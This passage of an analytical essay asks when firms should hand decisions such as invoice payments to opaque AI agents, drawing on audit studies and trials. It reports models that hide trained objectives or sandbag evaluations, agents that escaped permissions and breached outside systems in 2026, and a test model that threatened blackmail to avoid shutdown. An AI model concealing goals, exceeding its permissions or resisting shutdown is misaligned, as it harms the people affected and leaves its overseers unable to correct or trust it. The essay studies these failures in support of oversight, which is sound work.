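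Rabanser and colleagues also measured how well agents cope with changes in their surroundings and whether their stated confidence matches their results. Across 15 models released over 24 months, abilities improved much faster than overall reliability. Newer models may do better, but a rise in a provider's benchmark scores is not enough evidence that the next agent will make fewer mistakes at the firm. The researchers kept severe failures out of the overall score so that good average behaviour couldn't hide them. They mention Replit's programming assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

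*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agent failures as mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the invoice agent makes a £10 mistake once in 100 invoices and a £50,000 mistake once in 20,000. The small mistakes cost the firm an average of 10 pence per invoice and the large ones £2.50. A trial on 2,000 invoices would probably find about 20 small mistakes but have a 90 percent chance of finding no large ones, which account for nearly all of the expected loss.

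### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, shows what a deployer can learn without access to a model's weights or training data. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. According to OpenAI, the tool steps in only when there might be an error, and the clinician makes the decision. Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits, comparing those where the clinician had the tool with those where the clinician didn't, and independent physicians rated visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

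Researchers then ran a randomised trial at 16 of Penda's clinics, and the results came out in the summer of 2026. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial included more than 9,600 patients. According to ReachMD, the researchers assigned 52 clinicians to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of visits with the tool and 2.0 percent without. Records and treatment plans were better with the tool, but patients' short-term results were not measurably different.

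If the two groups had about 4,800 visits each, the difference amounts to roughly ten patients, which could easily be chance. The tool could plausibly have lowered the failure rate by as much as half a percentage point or raised it by as much as a full point. Penda now has good evidence that the tool improves its records. Without the second trial, it might also have assumed that fewer errors on paper would mean many fewer failed treatments, which it now has reason to doubt.

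Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician who said the tool helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Such a case matters greatly to the family but barely changes an average over thousands of visits, and the same is true of a rare harm. If the tool caused one fatal error in 10,000 visits, there would be about a 62 percent chance of seeing none in 4,800 visits. Alastair Denniston of the University of Birmingham concluded that clinics can safely integrate AI into their work. The trial supports that conclusion for common outcomes, with this tool and this model, when a clinician can overrule it.

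### Which tasks a test record can support

Testing works best for tasks that come up often, do little damage when they go wrong and have answers that somebody can check quickly. Coding repeat invoices from known vendors is a good example. A firm can collect thousands of cases, tolerate the mistakes it finds and keep checking a random sample after the trial. The agent also needs only to match the process it would replace. If the bookkeeper miscodes 1 invoice in 200, about 600 independent tests without an error would show that the agent is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk because human surgeons make many mistakes.

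Zhao recommends stating exactly what the evidence covers. In his example, a company accepts one version of a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5 percent per conversation. That would take 119 independent conversations without a serious failure. The building firm might write that the agent chooses the wrong account code for fewer than one in 650 repeat invoices under £2,000 from known vendors. The claim would lapse when the model, Microsoft's instructions or the mix of vendors changed.

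A track record provides little evidence about how well a system makes rare decisions. If the firm chooses a main subcontractor twice a year, it will have 20 cases after ten years, and even 20 good choices leave an upper bound of 14 percent on the failure rate. It may also take years to learn whether a choice was good. Where one mistake could bankrupt the firm or kill someone, an acceptable failure rate is likely to be in the bottom rows of the table or below them, which is lower than most deployers can test for.

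Decisions that someone wants to manipulate are even harder to test, however often they occur. An agent might correctly handle many honest requests to change a vendor's bank details, but the firm could learn almost nothing from that record about how the agent would handle a fraudster's request.

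## What inspection adds, and where it falls short

Tests reveal little about rare failures or inputs that an opponent has chosen, and inspection seems to offer a way round both problems. A trigger that appears in none of the building firm's test invoices must still have left some trace in the agent's weights. Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft gave the firm full access to the training data, weights, serving software and instructions. Auditors in staged experiments and the developers' own staff already have this kind of access, and their record gives an idea of how much it would help.

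### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The right-hand column below applies them to the invoice agent.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Count mistakes on invoices with known answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of the next token | See that "approve" beat "hold" by only 51 percent to 49 |
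| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, but no copy of the weights | Search for wording that changes a decision, on the developer's machines |
| White-box | The weights, the internal computation and the ability to fine-tune | Run the same search on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and internal test results | Discover that the data contained hardly any Portuguese invoices |

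Outside-the-box access is separate from the rest, since an auditor can have a model's weights without its training data, or the reverse.

White-box access makes the search for failures much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one token in a 300-token invoice could make the agent approve a payment it should hold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 30 million possible changes, and an auditor with black-box access would have to try them one at a time. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient g, which measures how the score for "approve" responds to slight changes in the input. The model represents each token as a list of numbers e, so the estimated effect of replacing one token is

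change in score ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

A single calculation gives g for every position in the invoice, and ranking all 30 million replacements then takes little compute. The auditor needs to test only the few hundred most promising. The estimate is rough because swapping a token is not a slight change. It also does not help against a backdoor that depends on a digital signature, since an almost correct signature works no better than a random one.

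Casper and colleagues add that fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. They also point out that a developer who knows an auditor's black-box test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and the results reflect how that system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over studying the weights alone. An auditor who studied only OpenAI's weights would learn nothing about Microsoft's instructions to the payables agent, while an ordinary test of the agent covers both. The claim that test results reflect behaviour in practice goes too far if a model can recognise tests, or if a provider gives auditors better service than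 customers. The two papers are still compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment on what auditors can find. The researchers gave a model an objective, trained it not to admit having that objective, and asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to look for anything worrying.

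The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during post-training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make. One document might claim that they overrate answers containing lists. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. Afterwards it also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a few habits.

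Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, analyzed the model's internal activity and asked the model ordinary questions. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find the objective.

This fits the view that access matters, but four teams are too few to establish it. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one in four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. And the data searches had invented documents to find, whereas no document would describe a bad habit that a model picked up from millions of slightly careless ratings. The experiment does show that auditors with the weights and data can uncover an objective that a model conceals, at least when someone has planted it in this way.

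### Larger trials of auditing tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat each audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right.

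With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second model write the openings of many texts, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but slightly lowered it on those with the stronger training against confession. The average across all tools was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

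More information sometimes misled the investigator. One white-box tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time investigating these false reports. The investigator's success rate with this tool fell to 22.3 percent. In other audits, the investigator had the right clue but did not form the right hypothesis.

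One of the hidden behaviours is like that of an agent that favours a particular supplier. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. The investigator did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of the versions with the milder training against confession. A provider can easily block this method, because it needs more control over the input format than a chat page allows.

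These results don't contradict Marks and colleagues, because the investigator had no tool for searching the training data, which may have been the most valuable thing the successful human teams had. The percentages are hard to apply to commercial models. Allowing ten guesses made success easier, but a stronger investigator would probably have found more. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

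Human auditors have done badly too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners in which auditors had the weights of five models and tried to identify which were concealing their abilities. They judged only one model correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models further, while random guessing would average two and a half. In the first round they wrongly suspected all three harmless models, so a firm that relied on such an audit could reject a good system as well as accept a bad one.

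### Models that anyone can inspect

Anyone can inspect a fully open model without asking permission, so these models are a natural test of how much inspection would help. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released Olmo 3 with the data for every stage of training, the training code, the logs and copies of the weights saved along the way (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Apertus, whose data summary earned high grades from the AI Accountability Lab, comes from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team published the scripts for rebuilding that data, along with some artificial text it had mixed in for research on data poisoning.

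Open-weight models allow much less inspection. A firm can study the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models, but it can't search the training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that developers of such models often reveal little about the data beyond the number of tokens.

Even with the data, nobody can read it all. Olmo 3's pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At three words for every four tokens and the same 250 words a minute, the reader who needed 1,500 years for 260 billion tokens would need

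(5.9 trillion × 0.75) / (250 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 34,000 years

A thousand people reading 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, would finish in about 150 years. Reading a sample would not find rare documents either. The training data of the previous model, OLMo 2, contains about 3.2 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a person who read a million documents at random, which would take more than eight years without a break, would have about an 8 percent chance of finding at least one.

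Software can search training data that is too large for people to read. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that links an answer from an OLMo model to passages in its training data. The tool first sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then find a phrase by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. For 4.6 trillion tokens, about 42 steps would be enough.

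The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. To put the distinctive ones first, it multiplies together how common each token is:

p(stretch) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × p(t₃) × …

OLMoTrace picks out long stretches of unusual words in OLMo's answers that also appear in its training data, and shows up to ten documents for each. The search took about four and a half seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. If an answer from OLMo includes a factual claim, a user can see where the same words appeared in the data and judge whether the website deserves trust.

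Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The tool also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when names in computer code were changed, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. It would be even less useful for the plasterer's invoice, because the agent's decision may be the single word "approve", which probably occurs in millions of documents.

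To learn whether a document d caused a decision, a researcher would have to compare two models:

influence of d = log P(decision, trained with d) − log P(decision, trained without d)

To test whether a document caused a model's behaviour, researchers would have to train the model again without it, and repeat this for every document in question. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. Researchers have quicker ways to approximate the result, but Liu and colleagues consider the classical methods unworkable for trillions of tokens.

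Open data is therefore most useful to someone who already has a suspicion. If the building firm suspected that a vendor had planted flattering pages about itself, it could search the data for the vendor's name. Without a suspicion, it would not know what to search for in 5.9 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who know as much about Apertus as anybody, still advise against deploying it without extensive adjustment and testing for the intended use. Choosing a fully open model would answer the objection that outsiders cannot inspect it, but the firm would still have to run the same trial on 2,000 invoices.

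### Reading the model itself

The weights are just as hard to read as the data. A programmer can often predict what an ordinary program will do by reading its source code. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, mostly have to run the model and measure its activations, the numbers it calculates for a given input. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that current methods need these activations or other internal states.

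A single activation is rarely informative, because the same unit of the network often responds to several unrelated things. One common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. Researchers label a feature, perhaps "overdue payment", based on which texts make it strong. They can also change its strength directly and see whether the model's answer changes, which is better evidence of what the feature does than the label is.

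*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026), a survey of the field, explains why a clean result from such methods proves little. The autoencoder only imitates the model's internal activity, and two networks can produce the same output by different calculations. Researchers who find no feature for deception have learned only that they recognised none in the imitation, and the model might still deceive in some other way. The survey adds that methods which work on familiar inputs can fail on new ones, and that the most detailed methods may cost too much to use on the largest models.

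Even so, some recent results are impressive. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active while Claude works. When Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

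The lens also exposed a weakness in a safety test. In an invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and had the means to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone who saw only the test results would have trusted the model too much.

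For the building firm, the most relevant example is prompt injection. When Claude read search results containing a hidden attempt to manipulate it, the patterns for "injection" and "fake" became active. An alarm based on these patterns could be useful even if its warnings were often wrong. Suppose 1 invoice in 1,000 contained hidden instructions, and the alarm flagged 90 percent of those invoices and 1 percent of the honest ones. About 8 percent of the flagged invoices would contain hidden instructions, but a firm with 500 invoices a month would have only five or six to check.

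Those rates are invented, and a handful of striking examples is too few to estimate real ones. The evidence also comes from a developer studying its own model. Anthropic calls the lens imperfect and reports that the patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed those patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts. If an agent coded routine invoices automatically, without relying on such patterns, the lens might show nothing when the agent made a mistake. Anthropic has published code for the method, so a firm could try it on an open-weight model, but not on a hosted one, because the provider keeps the activations.

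Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. They would generally let developers release systems that meet well-defined practical standards without waiting for complete understanding, except in high-stakes uses. The argument against delegation concerns those uses, and interpretability methods can't yet provide the understanding that the exception would require.

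### What the developers found and missed

OpenAI and Anthropic can inspect and change everything about their own models, so they come as close as anyone to meeting the control principle. Two sets of incidents in 2026 show that this access did not keep their models within bounds.

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach. OpenAI later said it had been testing several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards, and that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible. The models had communicated through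 unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used shared internal software in unexpected ways to communicate in May, and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Full access did not prevent the breach, but this doesn't show that careful inspection would have failed, because OpenAI had some of the evidence and didn't use it in time.

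Hugging Face had no access to the models. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It learned what the agent had done, but not which model was behind it. A deployer's logs can be similarly useful. The building firm could learn from its logs that the agent had changed a vendor's bank details, though it would probably need the provider's help to find out why.

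At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models, too, had breached three outside organisations, during evaluations dating back to April. An auditor who studied only the weights would have missed the fault, because it lay in how the test environment had been set up. Both companies were testing models on computer attacks, so the incidents provide little evidence about how often an invoice agent would exceed its permissions. They are, however, evidence against the idea that controlling a model's data, weights and software is enough to make its actions safe.

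Internal testing has also stopped a model before it reached customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. Customers could not have discovered this beforehand, because outsiders can run ordinary trials on an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. This fault would also matter to the building firm, whose safeguards include telling the agent which payments it may make.

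The reported reason concerns what the model did in tests, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI found the problem by reading the weights. OpenAI's advantage here was probably that it could test the model early, in an environment it designed. It also decided alone how to respond to the results. If it had judged them acceptable, the model could have reached the building firm through Microsoft, and the bookkeeper might never have heard about the tests.

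## When relying on a system one cannot inspect is reasonable

Even auditors who have a model's weights and data miss a lot, so a firm that waited until somebody fully understood its agent would wait a long time. Whether it should wait depends on the control principle (step 4 of the argument against delegation), under which nobody should give a system power over consequential decisions without control over what determines its behaviour. The principle is easiest to test when people risk only what is theirs, so for now we assume that the building firm pays for every mistake its payables agent makes and that the plasterer always gets his money on time.

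### The case for refusing

In *don't delegate decisions to LLMs*, Bill Mill says he finds language models useful for thinking, but argues that a passable impression of a person doesn't prove a model can do useful work on that person's behalf. He writes that anyone who gives decision-making authority to an "opaque random number generator" is inviting disaster. Randomness alone is a weak objection, since a program with random output might still pick the right account code 999 times in 1,000, which may be more often than the bookkeeper does. Mill is right that fluent text is poor evidence of competence, but a trial can show whether the agent does the work, which leaves his objection that the model is opaque.

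A stronger argument is that people often don't need an opaque system. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares two models that predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, takes more than 130 factors. The other model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everybody else. The two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives on data from Broward County, Florida.

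An algorithm found those three rules by minimising

(share of cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short model also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the formula would see this.

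Rudin distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. If a simpler model used to explain the original agrees with it in 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the original in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. The building firm should be similarly careful with the reasons its agent displays in the side panel.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule permits an opaque model that is clearly more accurate, although she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required one. She was writing in 2018, mostly about data that fits in a table. Accounts payable involves both that kind of data and messier documents. Reading a scan of a crumpled invoice takes something like a language model. Deciding whether to pay it may take only four checks,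 that the vendor is known, the bank account is unchanged, the invoice matches an order and it has not already been paid. If the firm can write those checks down and they work as well as the agent's judgement, it has no good reason to delegate the payment decision to a model, though it may still want one to read the invoices.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to one degree of autonomy and accept the rest. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the building firm.

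| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises an invoice |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Marks an invoice "routine" or "query" |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what values | Looks up a vendor |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Works through the whole mailbox |
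| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own payment program |

Up to the fourth level of autonomy, an agent's developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block messages to third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security holes they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues examined values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

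Mitchell and colleagues drew on product descriptions and earlier research, not on counts of accidents, so their analysis is better evidence for the direction of the risk than for its size. Some of it is also out of date. In early 2025 they wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases by themselves, because such an agent could drain a bank account. Ramp's system now pays eligible invoices, and programming agents that write and run code have become ordinary products. Their specific objection is to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", so it may not apply to an agent confined to a locked-down test machine, and it certainly doesn't apply to the payables agent, which is at the fourth level. Of these three positions, only Mill's is the strong version of the argument.

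DeVita argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* that serious decisions need moral knowledge, which people acquire by living among other people. If so, an AI system's good test record would not be enough to justify handing it such decisions. His example is an emergency room with more crash victims than its doctors can treat at once. The argument has some force there, but much less when a firm is deciding whether to risk £300 of its own money on an invoice.

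### What people already trust without looking inside

The three premises of the argument also apply to the bookkeeper. The firm did not choose what her teachers taught her, can't examine her brain and has no control over most of what she reads and hears, but it still lets her pay the bills. If the control principle had no exceptions, the firm couldn't employ anybody. Her employers also rely on pilots they have never met and on surgeons who operate on them while they are unconscious.

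Medicine has long relied on results without explanations. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review of research on doctors and AI, mentions that doctors used aspirin successfully as a painkiller while nobody understood its mechanism. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, explains that fully justifying a medical decision would require a model of the causes at work and principles for acting on it. Medicine often has no dependable model of those causes. London argues that in such a field, checking that a method works can matter more than explaining how it works.

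Durán and Jongsma took a similar view of medical AI in 2021. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), they argued that trust depends on the reliability of a system's outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. This is the best short answer to the control principle, but the comparison with aspirin is too favorable to language models. Decades of experience with aspirin still count because the molecule hasn't changed, whereas a provider can replace a model in an afternoon.

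In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges, recruiters and doctors, for example, don't have to explain every decision. There is also some psychological support for this worry. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues trace the harsher attitude to algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

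Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes the argument that demanding more transparency from AI than from people is mistaken because opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The problem is the step from comparable transparency to equal demands. A firm has good reason to open a sealed parcel from its bank without hesitation, but not an equally opaque one from a stranger. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise maintain that some situations justify stricter transparency for algorithms than for people. The comparison with doctors and pilots shows that people can reasonably rely on someone they can't inspect, but not that they can rely on a language model for the same reasons.

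### Penalties, licences and shared mistakes

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that human experts owe part of their credibility to institutions, including peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. A bookkeeper who steals, for example, can lose her job and go to prison. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add that a client can usually contest what a doctor or lawyer recommends and hold them to account. Someone who delegates to a language model may get a single answer without any reasoning they can dispute, and may have nobody to sue if it is wrong.

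Fear of lawsuits helps keep aspirin pure because the manufacturer can be held responsible for a bad tablet. A model can't be held responsible in this way, so the firm needs somebody answerable for the agent, which could be Microsoft if the contract said so. In practice, it is often unclear who is responsible. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, for instance, describes legal and professional responsibility as still unsettled when an AI-supported diagnosis contributes to a patient's harm. A firm that can't recover its losses from anyone has to count them in full when it decides what to delegate.

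Pilots and surgeons also have licences. An examiner licenses a pilot after watching her fly, without inspecting her brain, so the licence rests on something very like black-box testing. But the examiner can learn more from this test than from the same test of a model, because people are alike in well-known ways. A pilot who can land in a crosswind at three airports can almost certainly do it at a fourth, and she won't lose the ability if the airport's charts change typeface. Language models sometimes fail after changes that small, as the experiments on prompt layout showed.

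The most serious difference is that models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. Hard questions would cause some overlap anyway, so the models' choice of wrong answer is more revealing. Each of these questions had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among them at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23 percent of the models. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from that figure to 100 percent.

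*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two models guessing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because one was apparently built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed 99.87 percent of the time, and both were wrong on about 22 percent of all the questions. Neither company had publicly stated a direct relationship between the models. Agreement that close suggests a shared origin, which a customer who bought both for a second opinion would not have known about. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors.

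In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. If 15 models were each right only 80 percent of the time but made independent errors, their majority would be wrong on about 4 questions in 1,000, compared with 157 in 1,000 for the actual vote.

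These figures come from exam questions and may overstate the problem. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same answer, which could explain part of the similarity among the most accurate ones. People share misconceptions too, especially if they learned from the same textbooks, so a fair comparison would need people's answers to the same questions. Still, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that a second language model is a poor substitute for the bookkeeper as a check on the first.

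A mistake can also do more harm when many firms share it. A bookkeeper who misunderstands value added tax affects one firm. If thousands of firms use the same model, a fraudster who finds an invoice that deceives it can send copies to all of them at once. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", which found that widespread use of one algorithm can leave society worse off even if it makes each user more accurate. They stress that this is not inevitable, since differences in prompts, models and users may keep decisions varied. A firm that considers only its own interests can ignore most of this, but it should expect criminals to try harder to deceive a popular agent than to deceive its bookkeeper.

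### Accuracy, values and reach

People often delegate to imperfect agents, such as financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay and doctors who give their case less thought than they would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when this makes sense, considering an agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its values (how well its aims match those of the person delegating) and its reach (which choices are available to it).

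Their simplest example isolates accuracy by giving the firm and the agent the same goals. It has two possible states, such as an invoice being genuine or fake. The firm has no idea which is true, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. If the invoice is genuine, the agent gives a probability of 0.8 that it is genuine. If it is fake, the agent gives a probability of 0.9 that it is fake. Paying earns 1 if the invoice is genuine and loses 1 if it is fake, while holding the invoice does the reverse.

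If the firm decides alone, it expects to earn nothing from either option:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

If the invoice is genuine, the agent expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from paying and −0.6 from holding, so it pays. If the invoice is fake, the agent expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from paying and 0.8 from holding, so it holds. Either way it makes the right choice, and before anyone knows which state is real, the firm's expected payoff from delegating is

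0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

Since 1 is more than 0, the firm should delegate, even though the agent is never certain. The firm doesn't need to know how the agent forms its beliefs, but it does need to know that they lean the right way in both states. In practice, it needs some source for that knowledge.

Letting an agent settle every possible question is far more demanding. The firm would have to expect the agent's choice S to be at least as good as any option O in any decision problem whatever:

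E(S) ≥ E(O)

where E is the expected payoff by the firm's own lights. Herrmann and colleagues cite a proof that, even if the agent and the firm want exactly the same things, this holds only if the firm has "total trust". If the firm learned that the agent expected a new supplier to save it at least £500, the firm would have to expect at least £500 as well, and the same would have to be true of every other quantity and every other threshold.

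When values may differ too, universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. To prove this, suppose that in some situation the agent prefers the cheaper of two suppliers, while the firm would prefer the more dependable one even after learning what the agent believes and wants. Then consider a decision where these suppliers are the only options in that situation, and the choice makes no difference in any other situation. The firm does worse by delegating that decision. Since universal delegation covers every possible decision, one such disagreement is enough to rule it out.

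A firm that delegates only a limited class of decisions avoids most of these traps. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet that costs x and returns 1 if it rains. Someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 can delegate the bet to an agent that will give a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. The agent is badly underconfident, because it always rains when the agent says 0.6 and never rains when it says 0.4. At a price of 0.5, the person expects to gain nothing by betting without the agent. The agent buys the bet only when it will rain, which is half the time, so delegating is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At a price of 0.9, the agent refuses the bet even when it will rain, but the person would have refused it too, so delegating loses nothing. For this one kind of bet, delegating is never worse at any price and is better at prices between 0.4 and 0.6, even though the agent's probabilities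 are wrong.

The range of actions open to an agent can outweigh the other considerations. In another example, Alice can open three boxes with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has the same beliefs and goals, but he can also open two more boxes that average 2.5 and 5. If both leave the −1.67 box shut, Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9, counting the shut box as 0. Alice therefore does better to delegate, even if Bob charges a modest fee. A wider range of actions can also make things worse, since an agent with the firm's bank credentials can pay £80,000 to a stranger as well as collect early-payment discounts that the bookkeeper would miss.

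The theory assumes that agents pursue consistent aims and update their beliefs correctly. Herrmann and colleagues concede that neural networks may not behave like this, and argue that universal delegation would then be even harder to justify. That seems right, but the concession also weakens their more favorable conclusion about limited delegation, because a firm can't look up an agent's accuracy and values. It could try delegating and observe the results. In preliminary simulations, a learning procedure that did this tended to settle on the better policy. Herrmann and colleagues warn, however, that learning by trial becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A firm can adjust what it delegates after minor errors such as misfiled invoices, but a mistake that bankrupts it would leave no chance to adjust.

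### How the cost of a hidden failure changes the answer

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that the bookkeeper's errors cost the firm an average of £5 per decision and the agent's ordinary errors cost £2. The agent also has a small chance h, on each decision, of a hidden failure that costs C, such as obeying an instruction that a fraudster has put in an invoice. Delegation pays only if

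2 + h × C < 5

which means that h × C has to stay below £3.

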